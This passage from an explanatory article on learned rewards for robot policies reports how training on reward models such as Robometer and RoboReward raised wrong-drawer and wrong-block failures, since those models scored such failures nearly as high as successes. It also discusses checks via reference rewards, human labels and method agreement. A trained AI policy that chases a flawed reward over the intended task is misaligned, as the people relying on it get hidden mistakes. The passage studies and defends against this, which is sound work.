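| Trained on Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With any learned reward, training can make a type of failure more common even if successes score higher on average. Suppose training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy. The best policy then multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer, which was not produced by inverse reinforcement learning, gave an average reward of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 to all attempts, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures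 became more common.

An ordinary accuracy test had not revealed the problem. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures made little progress. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Luo, Xu and colleagues turned this into a check that needs only attempts by the initial policy. In a stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements of blocks would lead to more mistakes. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two. To prevent the increase, they put every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, redrew the images and scored those instead. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures, but it requires training in a simulator.

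### Without a true reward

Most of these experiments depend on a true reward that a programmer wrote. Outside simulation, a reward is worth learning because nobody can write it down, so there is no true reward to compare the learned one with using EPIC, DARD or STARC. One substitute is a reference reward fitted to a large amount of human feedback. If the reference's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε, then the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the reference plus ε. But establishing ε requires some access to what people want.

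People can also judge the behaviour of a retrained policy. The check in *CriticHack* used between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video, whereas one training run used 5,040. But the labels must include the relevant mistake, because someone who recorded only whether the middle drawer opened would have seen an improvement and missed the mistake.

Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a result is more likely to be right if several methods agree on it. However, this check can miss errors that the methods share. RoboReward, the other reward model tested on the drawer task, gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score of 0.95, and training on it increased wrong-drawer failures almost as much as training on Robometer did.
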